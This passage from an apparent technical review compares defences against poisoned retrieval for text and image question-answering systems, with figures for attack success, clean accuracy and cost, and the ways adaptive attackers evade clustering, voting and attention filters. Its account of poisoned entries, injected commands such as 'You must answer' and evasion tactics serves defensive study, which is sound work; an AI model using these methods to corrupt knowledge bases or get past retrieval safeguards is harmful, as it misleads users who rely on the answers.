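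Average time per query on Places365 rose by a factor of 1.85, from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. This increase is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that retrieval takes the same amount of computation as before. If the system has already computed the entries' embeddings, it only has to encode the query, and a few extra tokens should add far less than three seconds. The measurement may include recomputing the embeddings of candidate entries, which a working system would avoid.

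### RoCLIP and other robust encoders

RoCLIP protects a different stage, when CLIP learns from image-text pairs that attackers may have poisoned. Every few passes through the training data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption from a varied pool instead of the image's own caption. This makes CLIP less likely to associate an image with a false caption.

Liu, Lai and colleagues applied the same idea after retrieval. Their version matches each retrieved image with the most similar text in the database and uses the result to re-rank the candidates. This needs no retraining, but it adds work to every query, raising the average time to 3.08 times that of the undefended system.

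Replacing a caption can remove an attacker's instructions even if the image stays in the top-k. This may be why RoCLIP cut attack success on WebQA from 87% to 38% while poison still reached the top three for 83% of questions. However, RoCLIP did not restore the right evidence, and only 17% of answers matched the clean ones.

The comparison favours DSPrompt in one respect, because none of the tested attacks was adapted to get past it. For the whole-class attack, the researchers used a version that Zhang and colleagues had designed to get past RoCLIP. This version perturbs the image to match both the query and the poisoned caption, so that matching the image with a text again tends to return the same caption.

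Other researchers have trained CLIP encoders to resist perturbations and tested them in retrieval, but with altered queries instead of poisoned entries. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) changes one or two characters in a text query, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) perturbs a query image. An attacker who poisons a knowledge base must instead make a perturbed image outrank all the genuine entries for a query the attacker doesn't control.

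### Whether the test attacks targeted the defended encoder

In their appendices, Liu, Lai and colleagues describe testing with poisoned samples generated under each attack's original settings. They do not mention recomputing the attacks against the encoder with its soft prompts. The simulated attacker adapted to the defence during training, but the attackers in the final tests apparently did not.

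This is a serious gap because images perturbed for one retriever rarely work against another, as Ju and colleagues and Shereen and colleagues found. Switching to a different ordinary retriever might therefore have stopped many of the same poisoned entries.

DSPrompt's encoder stays close to the original, though, so perturbations should carry over to it more easily than to an unrelated model. The large drop in poison retrieval is some evidence that training made the encoder less sensitive to these particular perturbations, but an attacker might still find new ones that work.

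The researchers could train soft prompts without the simulated attacker and test them on the same poisoned entries, which would show how much any small change to the encoder helps. They could also recompute the attacks against the finished encoder. The training procedure already recomputes them at every training step, but the researchers don't report how often the simulated entries still reached the top three at the end of training. The simulated attacker was also weaker than the test attackers, which used 100 to 500 steps instead of 20 and allowed larger pixel changes.

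An operator could train its own set of soft prompts and keep it secret, so that an attacker could not tailor images to its exact encoder. Shereen and colleagues found that perturbing a page for several models at once did not help unless the target model was among them. However, an attacker who knew the original encoder could train several sets of soft prompts with the published method and perturb an image to fool all of the resulting encoders. These would resemble the operator's encoder much more closely than unrelated models do, so secrecy might protect less than these results suggest.

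### Whether the defence detects pixels or instructions

DSPrompt may work partly by responding to the poisoned text. Every simulated entry contains a stock reply or a false answer, often with a command such as "You must answer", which genuine captions rarely contain. Since DSPrompt also changes the text encoder, training could lower the loss by moving such text away from the queries, without making the image encoder any less sensitive.

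The test attacks contain similar text. The whole-class attack includes the answer "I don't know", and the InfoSeek example includes "Sorry, I don't know". Liu, Lai and colleagues describe the attack on all questions as unseen in training, but one of their 22 query-based templates contains a claim that the image and caption are always relevant, followed by an instruction to give a set answer. Ha and colleagues' caption for that attack follows the same pattern. This overlap may help explain why DSPrompt did best against that attack.

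The attack by Ju and colleagues would test the premise better, because it combines perturbed photos with true captions that contain no instructions. Nobody has reported testing DSPrompt against this attack with images computed for its own encoder. If DSPrompt stopped those images, the likely reason would be its reduced sensitivity to pixels.

### False captions and realistic edits

A fluent false caption is relevant to the question, so the premise doesn't apply to it. The retriever could rank a caption with the wrong colours below the true one only if it had information about which colours Branch sells. The anchor loss may even keep the false caption from dropping in rank, because it holds the genuine caption's embedding in place and the two embeddings are close together.

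The same problem arises with Liang and colleagues' edited photos, with copied query photos and with generated pictures of the right kind of chair. In each case, the encoder correctly recognises the subject, so making it less sensitive to small pixel changes would not remove the similarity.

The experiments could not show whether DSPrompt prevents a poisoned entry's edited photo from misleading the generator. Liu, Lai and colleagues gave the generator the query's photo but only the captions of the retrieved entries, each cut to 300 characters. Their attack success rates therefore apply to systems that pass on only the text of retrieved entries. In a system that also passes on the images, a poisoned entry could mislead the generator through its picture, even if its caption were accurate.

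The premise applies partly to the medical attack by Yang and colleagues. A less sensitive encoder might reduce the effect of the attack's pixel changes. But chest X-rays are so alike that, for some patients, the system could still retrieve an altered report attached to an unperturbed scan, and nothing in the scan's pixels would distinguish that entry from a genuine record.

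## Comparing retrieved entries with one another

Retraining the retriever does little against a false caption that is relevant to the question, so some poisoned entries will still reach the top-k. If genuine entries reach it too, the system can compare them all before it answers. For example, if seven listings give black and grey as the colours of Branch chairs and an eighth gives only white, the eighth is probably wrong.

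These defences use either voting, which assumes that clean entries outnumber poisoned ones, or clustering, which assumes that poisoned entries have a different structure, usually because several of them make the same false claim in similar words. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. If four out of five entries agree closely, a voting method accepts their answer, while a clustering method may delete all four.

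Most of this work compares short passages of text. Researchers have tried only a few simple comparisons on images, so the main methods' performance on images has to be inferred from how they work.

### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the voting approach with a defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single poisoned passage can override the others. RobustRAG keeps them apart:

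1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups that do not overlap, by default with one passage in each.
2. The language model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. The system combines the answers by a rule that limits how much any one of them can change the result.

One poisoned passage can then corrupt only one of the separate answers. These answers are hard to combine because free text varies in wording. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing, but a simple count would treat them as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions.

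In keyword aggregation, the system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer gains an attacker nothing. For short answers, the system keeps the keywords whose count reaches

threshold = min(0.2 × number of answers other than "I don't know", 3)

and the model writes the final answer from those keywords, without the passages. With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a word that only the poisoned passage produced drops out. With five answers the threshold is 1 and every keyword gets through, so an operator who retrieves only five entries would need different settings.

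Decoding aggregation combines the passages as the model writes its answer. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word from each passage separately. The system adds up each word's probabilities across the passages and picks the word with the highest total. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. For long answers, if the top two totals are close, the system instead uses the word the model would have chosen without retrieval.

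The same procedure could work with images. A vision-language model would answer from one image and its caption at a time, and the system would combine the answers as text. But each entry would have to contain enough information to answer the question. Some WebQA questions need two images, and a model that receives them separately can't compare them. Giving the model larger groups of entries would help only if both images were in the same group.

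### How many poisoned entries a vote can survive

Certified robustness is a proof that an answer stays correct whatever an attacker does with up to a stated number of retrieved entries. The proof is simplest for a plain vote, which RobustRAG uses for multiple-choice questions. Suppose that c of the separate answers are correct, r support the strongest rival, and the attacker replaces m entries. In the worst case, all m had supported the correct answer and now support the rival. The correct answer still wins if

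c − m > r + m, which is the same as c − r > 2m

| Separate answers | Correct | For the strongest rival | Replaced entries the result survives | Worst-case vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 0 |

In the first row, a fourth replaced entry would turn the vote into 4 to 5. The last row covers the MultimodalQA poisoning tests that pass a single entry to the generator, where nothing can be certified. Liu and colleagues' attack is even harder to defend against by voting, because its five poisoned entries often take all three available places. When they do, the false answer wins unanimously.

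An attacker can also remove correct votes without adding false ones. The perturbed photos used by Ju and colleagues displace useful evidence but have correct captions, so a careful model should answer "I don't know" from each. Such an entry reduces the correct answer's lead by one vote instead of two. With six of them, the correct answer would still win the 8 to 1 vote, by 2 to 1. But in a system that retrieves only three entries, three such photos would leave no votes.

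Certifying keyword aggregation takes more work. Some keywords appear in enough honest answers to pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, and others cannot reach it even with the attacker's help. The attacker can affect only whether the remaining keywords pass. The certification procedure generates a final answer for every combination of these keywords and records the worst one, but it fails if there are too many combinations. It needs clean passages and the correct answer, so a developer can use it to evaluate a system on test questions but not to assure a user that a particular answer is safe.

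### What RobustRAG achieved

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten passages per question from Google Search, and allowed the attacker one poisoned passage. On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, they certified 69% to 71% of answers as correct, depending on the model. For short written answers, the range was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Voting among fixed options is evidently much easier to certify than combining free text.

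Certified accuracy is a minimum, and a real attack may do much less damage. With keyword aggregation and the Mistral-7B model, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 71% without an attack and 72% under each of two known attacks, while certified accuracy was 38%. A better attack might reduce accuracy, but not below 38% on those questions. Across the short-answer tests, the two attacks produced the attacker's answer for 37% to 97% of questions without a defence and for at most 15% with RobustRAG. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

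RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. On short answers, it lowered clean accuracy by at most seven percentage points, probably because it had ten passages that often repeated the same facts. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG with only five passages, using GPT-4o as the generator. Clean accuracy fell from 82% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Multimodal systems usually retrieve five entries or fewer, so their losses should be closer to those in *ShieldRAG*.

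### Finding the majority among embeddings

Writing a separate answer for every passage is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the majority among the embeddings, before the model writes anything. It retrieves eight texts, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group by joining its three embeddings end to end. It then finds the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups, and gives the generator a weighted average of that group's embeddings.

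The method requires a majority of groups to be free of poison. With one poisoned text among the eight, as in the main tests, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two only 20 are, so the requirement is not met.

With PRA-RAG defending Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 1% of Natural Questions and 3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 9% and 24% with RobustRAG, and 46% and 48% without a defence. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, against about 26 for RobustRAG. However, it answered only 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly under attack, compared with RobustRAG's 56%. An averaged embedding may lose details that these questions depend on.

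The certificate is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which poisoning can move the chosen embedding, but does not guarantee that the answer stays correct. Under attack, the average limits were between 0.84 and 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Limits this wide would allow a large change in meaning.

Tan and colleagues write that they do not assume strict separation between clean and poisoned passages. Yet in their appendix they assume that every group containing a poisoned text lies outside the region of clean groups, and they describe this as necessary for selecting clean evidence. Their results suggest that separation matters more than the majority condition. When four of 20 texts were poisoned, clean groups were a minority at every group size tested, but attacks still succeeded at most 3% of the time. The poisoned texts probably stood apart from the others in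 the embedding space, as they do in a plot in the paper.

Realistically edited images and captions with one false detail do not stand out in this way, so a method that picks the most central entries could easily include them. The same problem would affect *RAGSentinel* (2026), which estimates the honest majority from the geometric median of the retrieved texts. This median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of the texts.

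### Removing groups that agree too closely

Clustering defences target attacks that add several passages supporting the same false answer. Wei and colleagues describe and test TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and looks for groups whose passages are suspiciously similar. It also checks how many word sequences the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding clean passages along with poisoned ones. It then compares the remaining information with the model's internal knowledge.

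Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, rely on structure alone. Their system retrieves ten texts instead of the usual five and, where two are nearly identical, keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then clusters the rest, with a distance limit that it calculates afresh for each query. Each cluster of at least three texts gets a score:

suspicion = similarity to the query × log(number of texts + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's centre

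The system deletes the cluster with the highest score, so it treats a large, tight cluster close to the question as the most suspicious. However, good evidence on a well-documented fact might also form such a cluster.

The structure was common in known attacks, with all the retrieved poisoned texts falling into one cluster in 862 of 900 test cases. With five poisoned texts per question and Llama-2-13B as the generator, GuardRAG reduced attack success from 77–87% to 2–8% on three datasets. Given the same ten candidates, RobustRAG left attack success at 62–76%, as expected when up to half of the votes are poisoned.

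On clean data, GuardRAG deleted 11% of legitimate texts and accuracy was 90%. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, it deleted 36% and accuracy fell to 72%. An online shop could easily contain such paraphrases, since many sellers reword the same manufacturer's description.

Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. Those who split the five poisoned texts into groups of three and two succeeded only 6% of the time. Those who used feedback from the defence to choose less similar texts succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence, and accuracy fell to 64%. GuardRAG is also weak against one or two poisoned texts, which cannot form a cluster of three on their own.

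The choice of clustering algorithm makes a large difference. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested a related defence, RAGDefender, on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 3% of the time with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, compared with 10% with K-means and 32% with DBSCAN. GuardRAG also uses agglomerative clustering. When Jiao and colleagues switched it to DBSCAN, GuardRAG deleted 48% of the clean texts on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

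Images would make genuine and poisoned clusters harder to tell apart. Several genuine photos of one chair should form a tight cluster because they show the same object. Liu and colleagues' five copied photos would form an even tighter cluster, but if GuardRAG compared images, its duplicate check would remove all but one of them. The remaining copy could not form a suspicious cluster by itself, and one copy is often enough for the attack to succeed.

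### Removing the passage with too much influence

A lone poisoned passage leaves no cluster, but it has to influence the answer more than the honest passages do. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, estimate this influence from the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each part of the input. A passage's score is

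score = attention from the answer to the passage ÷ attention from the answer to all passages

The sum can cover the whole passage or only the five or ten word pieces that receive the most attention. If the scores vary by more than a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variation is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects to be poisoned, which was one out of ten in the main tests. For commercial models with hidden attention weights, the filter can use another model's weights.

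Choudhary and colleagues report average attack success rates of 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8% on three sets of questions, compared with up to 88% for undefended systems. These averages match their detailed results only if the best of the three versions of the score is picked for each model and attack, and an operator could not know in advance which version that would be. Using whole-passage scores throughout gives 7.5%, 6.7% and 7.0%, still a large improvement. Clean accuracy fell by about four or five percentage points. Accuracy under attack was level with that of RobustRAG's keyword version on one set of questions, five points higher on another and two points lower on the third.

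To test the filter's limits, they built an attack that searches for wording that produces the false answer while spreading attention evenly over the passages. It succeeded at most 35% of the time, or on seven of only 20 questions per dataset. The attacker needed access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages, and up to almost three hours (10,000 seconds) of computing per question. They conclude that an attack must lose some effectiveness to become less visible. The experiment supports this for their search method, but a method that needs less computing might still exist.

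The filter relies on at least two genuine passages containing the correct answer. If only one does, attention may concentrate on that passage and the filter may delete it. This seriously limits the filter on questions with only one genuine source, such as those from MultimodalQA.

Images raise a further difficulty because visual evidence can be spread over many patches, whereas the few most attended word pieces in a poisoned passage often name the false answer. Attention may also fail to distinguish a real photo from an edited one, because the question directs it to the same detail in both.

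### From one poisoned document to five

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five defences against attacks that add a single short document. The tests covered five attacks, six language models and three datasets, with five passages retrieved per question. The table averages the results over all 90 combinations.

| Defence | Method | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% | 34–99% |
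| Paraphrase | Rewords the question | 65% | 28–99% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters passages and checks them against the model's knowledge | 53% | 17–87% |
| InstructRAG | Prompts the model to evaluate the passages critically | 38% | 4–92% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 37% | 4–86% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate passages and votes | 19% | 3–44% |

RobustRAG had the lowest average attack success rate, as expected with one poisoned passage among five. Attacks against it succeeded more often on HotpotQA (30% on average) than on the other two datasets (13%). Zhurekbay and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the defended systems, so RobustRAG may have gained part of its advantage by giving up correct answers. Wei and colleagues found that this loss was substantial with five passages.

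Wei and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents instead, choosing at random among three attack methods for each one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker's answer appeared at the following rates across three datasets:

| Poisoned documents per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–33% | 15–22% | 3–12% |
| 3 | 41–64% | 31–43% | 7–15% |
| 5 | 64–88% | 56–84% | 13–21% |

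With five poisoned documents, RobustRAG was barely better than no defence. TrustRAG probably remained effective because it also uses the model's own knowledge. Without retrieval, the same model answered 56% to 82% of these questions correctly. The generators that Ju and colleagues tested on InfoSeek could answer far fewer of the questions without retrieval, so using the model's own knowledge would help much less there.

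The two tests gave very different results for TrustRAG. With Llama-3.1-8B and one poisoned document, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured attack success rates of 39% to 81%, while Wei and colleagues measured 3% to 12%. The two teams used different attacks and scoring rules, and may also have implemented TrustRAG differently. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answer the response supported.

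Wei and colleagues' own defence, ShieldRAG, looks for new evidence when the original set may be mostly poisoned. It gets a candidate answer from each passage, then searches again with each candidate, excluding the passages that produced them. The model answers from the new evidence and its own knowledge. With five poisoned documents in the collection, attacks succeeded 5% to 14% of the time. Excluding earlier passages works well when there are only five poisoned documents, but an attacker with more could also fill the second set of results. Rewriting the poisoned documents to pass the system's filter raised attack success on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%.

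### What a certificate for images would need

The direct evidence on images comes from simpler methods and is discouraging. Removing outliers among the retrieved entries barely helped against the medical attack by Yang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues gave the generator three images instead of one, which lowered attack success only from 70.6% to 63.1%. Neither experiment tested isolating the entries and taking a vote, so neither shows how well RobustRAG's approach would work.

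The proof behind RobustRAG requires that each separate answer depend on only one group of entries and that a fixed rule combine the answers, so the entries do not have to be text. A vision-language model could meet both requirements. The harder problem is finding enough independent entries for each query. Even if every honest answer is correct, a plain vote needs at least 2m + 1 entries to withstand m replaced entries, which means three entries for one replacement and seven for three.

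Independence matters because ten sellers who copy the same product photo and description add ten votes but only one piece of evidence, and any error in the original is repeated in all ten entries. The certificate also does not establish how many poisoned entries will reach the top-k. An attacker who can add any number of entries can exceed any limit, so the operator would have to cap the number of votes from each contributor or give trusted sources more weight.

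The system would also need a rule for combining claims drawn from images. Voting is straightforward when the question has a short list of possible answers, such as the number of toes on a rooster's foot. Open-ended answers are harder to combine, because one response may describe a chair as white and another as cream. The model should answer "I don't know" when an image does not show the relevant detail, because a guess from general knowledge would count as a vote even though it is not based on the image. The image and caption of one entry should share a single vote, since otherwise a poisoned entry would get two.

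Majority voting is the wrong rule for some questions. If most photos show a black Branch chair and one shows a grey one, both colours may be genuine, and a vote would discard the grey. Accepting every colour that appears in any photo would let a single poisoned entry add a false one. Requiring at least m + 1 entries for each colour stops m poisoned entries from adding a false colour by themselves, but it also discards any real colour that too few photos show. In medicine, the retrieved scans belong to different patients, so the most common diagnosis among them may be wrong for the patient in the query.

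## Choosing which evidence to trust when answering

Comparing entries does not help when all the retrieved text is false, or when only one entry is relevant to the question. The system can still decide not to use what it has retrieved. If the listings for Branch chairs look unreliable, it could answer from the photos alone or from what the generator learned in training. In the defences described here, the generator or a second model makes that decision.

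### Asking the generator to be sceptical

The simplest approach is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) told text-only systems to give the answer they thought correct if they judged the retrieved passages to be wrong or misleading. With one false passage, this generally improved the answers of the stronger models of the time, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It sometimes made the answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B worse, probably because a model with less knowledge has less to check a passage against. For the stronger models, the benefit grew as the number of false passages rose from one to five out of ten.

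Even with the instruction, every model did worse with a single false passage than with no retrieval. False evidence is hard to override once a generator has processed it. Ha and colleagues also conclude that models follow retrieved poison over their own knowledge, but they had removed every question that either of their two models could answer alone, so there was little correct knowledge to override. Liang and colleagues provide better evidence. Their edited images misled generators more than 60% of the time on questions the generators could answer without retrieval. A safer design gets the parametric answer in a separate call, before any evidence can influence it.

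### A test with polluted text and images

In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) built a defence of this kind and a test for it, QIMG-7. The test has 110 questions that need answers of several sentences, such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?" Fifty come from the LongFact question set, and 20 each from Biography, AlpacaFact and FAVA. For each question, the researchers collected five text passages and an image, then made false versions, which they call polluted. They give this evidence directly to the system, so the test does not measure how often an attacker could get false evidence retrieved.

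A language model rewrote each passage to contain at least two factual errors while staying on topic. The image pollution takes seven forms:

- a false caption on the original image
- an image taken from a different question
- a realistic edit that changes what the image shows
- a false statement written across the image
- a small patch computed to move the image's embedding towards a false concept
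- a blend of the image with another picture
- the style of another picture applied to the image.

Each question appears with clean or polluted text and with the clean image or one of the seven polluted ones. That makes 16 combinations per question and 1,760 test cases for each method.

GPT-4o-mini scored every answer against trusted evidence, giving 1 for a supported answer, 0.5 for a partly supported one, 0.25 for an uncertain one and 0 for an unsupported one. The support score is the average of these marks. Eletter and colleagues calculated it separately for clean and polluted text, and the balanced score is the mean of the two.

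### Three answers and a rule for choosing between them

The defence, source-aware trust resolution, first generates three answers in separate calls: the parametric answer, one based on the text passages, and one based on the text and the image together. In the version with the best balanced score, Field-Selector, another model call reads the question, the passages, the image's caption and source details, and the three answers. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use. A fixed rule then decides:

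1. If the text is conflicting, weak or suspicious, use the parametric answer.
2. Otherwise, if the model proposed the text-only answer or the answer from all the evidence, use that one.
3. If it proposed anything else, or its output is unusable, use the parametric answer.

The model also rates the image and scores the three answers, but the rule ignores both. The text rating matters most. Removing it from the prompt lowered support on LongFact with polluted text from 0.958 to 0.720, while removing any other field lowered support by at most 0.012.

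Field-Selector was compared with two simpler methods, TextTrust and Answer-Consensus. TextTrust takes only the question and the passages as input. It uses the text-only answer if the passages seem trustworthy and the parametric answer if they do not, so it never uses an image. Answer-Consensus picks whichever of the three answers is worded most like the other two.

| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Balanced score |
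|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric answer | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| All evidence | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

With all the evidence in one prompt, polluted text cut support from 0.908 to 0.490, even though the prompt included instructions to prefer information that was consistent across sources and to express uncertainty if the evidence was unreliable.

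Answer-Consensus did not help, because two of its three answers draw on the same polluted passages and tend to agree. RobustRAG avoids this by drawing each answer from a different passage before voting.

Field-Selector's balanced score is 0.015 higher than TextTrust's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.036, so the test does not establish that looking at image captions and candidate answers improves the score. Field-Selector was clearly better on clean text. Retrieval raised support there by 0.152 over the parametric answer, and Field-Selector kept about three quarters of that gain, while TextTrust kept less than half.

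Field-Selector scored higher than using all the evidence with every judge tested, but the size of its lead varied. When six other models rescored a sample of 512 answers, the lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.20.

### When the defence is worth its cost

The balanced score treats clean and polluted text as equally common. In most working systems, pollution would affect far fewer questions, and the loss on clean text would count for more. Compared with using all the evidence, Field-Selector loses 0.027 on clean text and gains 0.261 on polluted text. It breaks even when the share of questions with polluted text is

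0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.261) ≈ 0.09

so it raises average support only if pollution affects more than about 9% of questions. For TextTrust, the figure is about 21%. An operator might still want the defence at lower rates, since a confident false answer can do more harm than a vague one, and an average score does not fully capture that.

Field-Selector needs four model calls per question. Eletter and colleagues estimate its cost at $1.14 per 1,000 questions at GPT-4o-mini's prices, against $0.56 for a single answer from all the evidence. TextTrust would cost about $0.23, less than the undefended system, because it never processes the image.

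### How much the parametric answer is worth

When the text was polluted, Field-Selector used the parametric answer in 98.9% of cases. Its score of 0.751 therefore comes almost entirely from the generator's own knowledge, and is no better than the 0.765 that the generator achieved without retrieval. The defence detected and discarded the polluted evidence but gained nothing useful from it.

Its success therefore depends on what the generator already knows, as the results for each question set show.

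| Question set | All evidence, clean text | All evidence, polluted text | Parametric answer, polluted-text cases | Field-Selector, polluted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.988 | 0.672 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| AlpacaFact | 0.969 | 0.525 | 0.880 | 0.808 |
| Biography | 0.834 | 0.267 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| FAVA | 0.841 | 0.495 | 0.588 | 0.609 |

GPT-4o-mini could answer nearly all the LongFact questions from memory, so falling back on memory lowered its score very little. On Biography and FAVA, Field-Selector still did far better than trusting polluted text, but it scored more than 0.2 below what was possible with clean evidence.

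Operators usually add retrieval for questions that the generator cannot answer alone. Ha and colleagues tested only such questions, which made up about half of each of their datasets. Their generators would almost never answer these correctly by falling back on what they learned in training. The fallback could still keep the attacker's answer out. A reply of "I don't know" would serve the shopper better than a false answer, though it would not tell them which colours the chair comes in.

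At least one of Ha and colleagues' two models could answer the other half, so the fallback has some value on ordinary questions. Newer generators can probably answer more of these questions, but they still cannot answer questions about a shop's current stock or the contents of a hospital's archive unless someone gives them that information.

Falling back also lets an attacker suppress good evidence. Someone who only wants to make answers worse could add a passage that openly contradicts the genuine ones. If the selector then rates the text as conflicting, the system discards all of it. QIMG-7 does not cover this case, because the five passages are either all clean or all polluted.

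### Models that trust too much or too little

Eletter and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, each acting as both generator and selector.

| Model | All evidence: clean text | All evidence: polluted text | Field-Selector: clean text | Field-Selector: polluted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.881 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.504 | 0.861 | 0.709 |
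| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 | 0.287 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.748 | 0.255 |

With Llama, the defence made answers worse when the text was polluted, lowering support from 0.376 to 0.255. The model seems to have rated much of the false text as trustworthy, in which case the rule would often have chosen an answer based on it. Qwen, by contrast, scored almost the same on clean and polluted text, which suggests that it fell back most of the time regardless of the evidence. This protected it from false text but lost most of the benefit of retrieval.

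Only the two OpenAI models distinguished clean from polluted text well enough to make the method useful. All four models tested are small and date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may judge evidence better. An operator would need to test the selector on both clean and false evidence from its own knowledge base, since a selector can get a good balanced score and still reject too much clean evidence or accept too much false evidence.

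The false text may also have been unusually easy to recognise. The language model rewrote each passage separately, so the five versions could contradict one another as well as the truth. TextTrust rejected the polluted text for all 110 questions. An attacker like the one studied by Liu and colleagues, who writes all five entries to support the same false answer, would leave fewer contradictions. Field-Selector could still detect that the text disagreed with the parametric answer, but the same disagreement appears whenever genuine evidence corrects the generator's mistake. Eletter and colleagues did not test such a coordinated attack.

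### Why polluted images made little difference

When the text was clean, replacing the clean image with a polluted one changed average support by at most 0.026 for any method that used image information. Polluting the text while leaving the image clean lowered support by 0.093 to 0.424. This seems to conflict with the success of Liang and colleagues' edited images.

The difference lies mainly in the questions. The four sets behind QIMG-7 consist of written questions about facts, and the text passages usually contain the answer. The generator receives five passages and one image and is told to prefer what the sources agree on. The passages outnumber a false image, which may also concern a detail that the answer would not mention. Liang and colleagues asked about visible details, such as the number of toes on a rooster's foot, and gave the generator only the poisoned image, so nothing else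 in the prompt could correct it.

In one QIMG-7 case, a question asked for a biography of William Post, but the clean passages were mostly about other things and did not help. The polluted image carried the words "inventor of the microwave oven", and the answer generated from all the evidence repeated the claim. Field-Selector rejected that answer and used the parametric one, which described a lottery winner of that name but got biographical details wrong, including his date of birth. The judge gave it full marks despite these errors.

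The selection models also receive only the image's caption and source details, not the image itself, so an edit to the pixels can influence them only through the answer the generator produced from all the evidence. Field-Selector chose that answer in 6% of cases with clean text and in none with polluted text, so a false image had very little chance of affecting the result. This does not explain why the undefended system was also barely affected, because its generator did receive the pixels.

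Field-Selector would probably do badly on the questions Liang and colleagues used, because their system retrieves only images and there would be no text passages to rate. If the selector rated the missing text "weak", the rule would always choose the parametric answer and no image would ever be used. If it rated an accurate automatic caption as trustworthy text, it would have no basis for flagging the edited picture. A system that relies on images would need a selector that can inspect them and a rule that can use an image even when the text is rated weak.

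A suspicious image can also lead the system to discard good text. In a case about the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the passages were clean and useful, but the image had a false caption naming a competitor's report. Soft-Conductor, a variant of the defence that can also write a combined answer, fell back to saying it could not provide the information. The judge scored this reply 0 and the answer from all the evidence 1.

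### Checking claims before using the text

The text-only defence in *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the sound parts of the retrieved text, whereas a selector that rates all the text at once must keep or reject it as a whole. The defence splits 20 retrieved passages into sentences, uses a small language model to decide which sentences from different passages support or contradict each other, and removes those that fit badly with the rest. The generator then answers from the remaining sentences, or without evidence if they fail a final check.

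Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini, the generator, averaged 76 out of 100 on a score of factual accuracy and coverage. The table shows the averages with retrieval.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary system | MIRAGE | Share of questions on which MIRAGE used the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85 | 88 | 87% |
| Half polluted | 54 | 83 | 49% |
| All polluted | 40 | 78 | 0% |

The result with half the passages polluted is the most encouraging because it is well above what the generator achieved alone. When all the passages were polluted, MIRAGE again relied entirely on the generator's knowledge. The researchers attribute its small lead over the system without retrieval partly to a more cautious prompt.

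The final check may be weaker than these figures suggest. It accepts the evidence even if as many as 98% of the links between the remaining sentences are contradictions, provided the sentences come from at least two websites. Removing the website condition lowered the score on fully polluted evidence from 78 to 57, while removing the contradiction condition lowered it only to 74. The model that wrote the false passages had instructions to leave out web addresses, and MIRAGE labels a passage's website "unknown" if it finds no address. If the false passages lacked addresses, the check could have recognised them by that instead of by their content. An attacker could meet the website condition by publishing on two sites, and the researchers acknowledge that false claims repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

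### Training the generator to judge each entry

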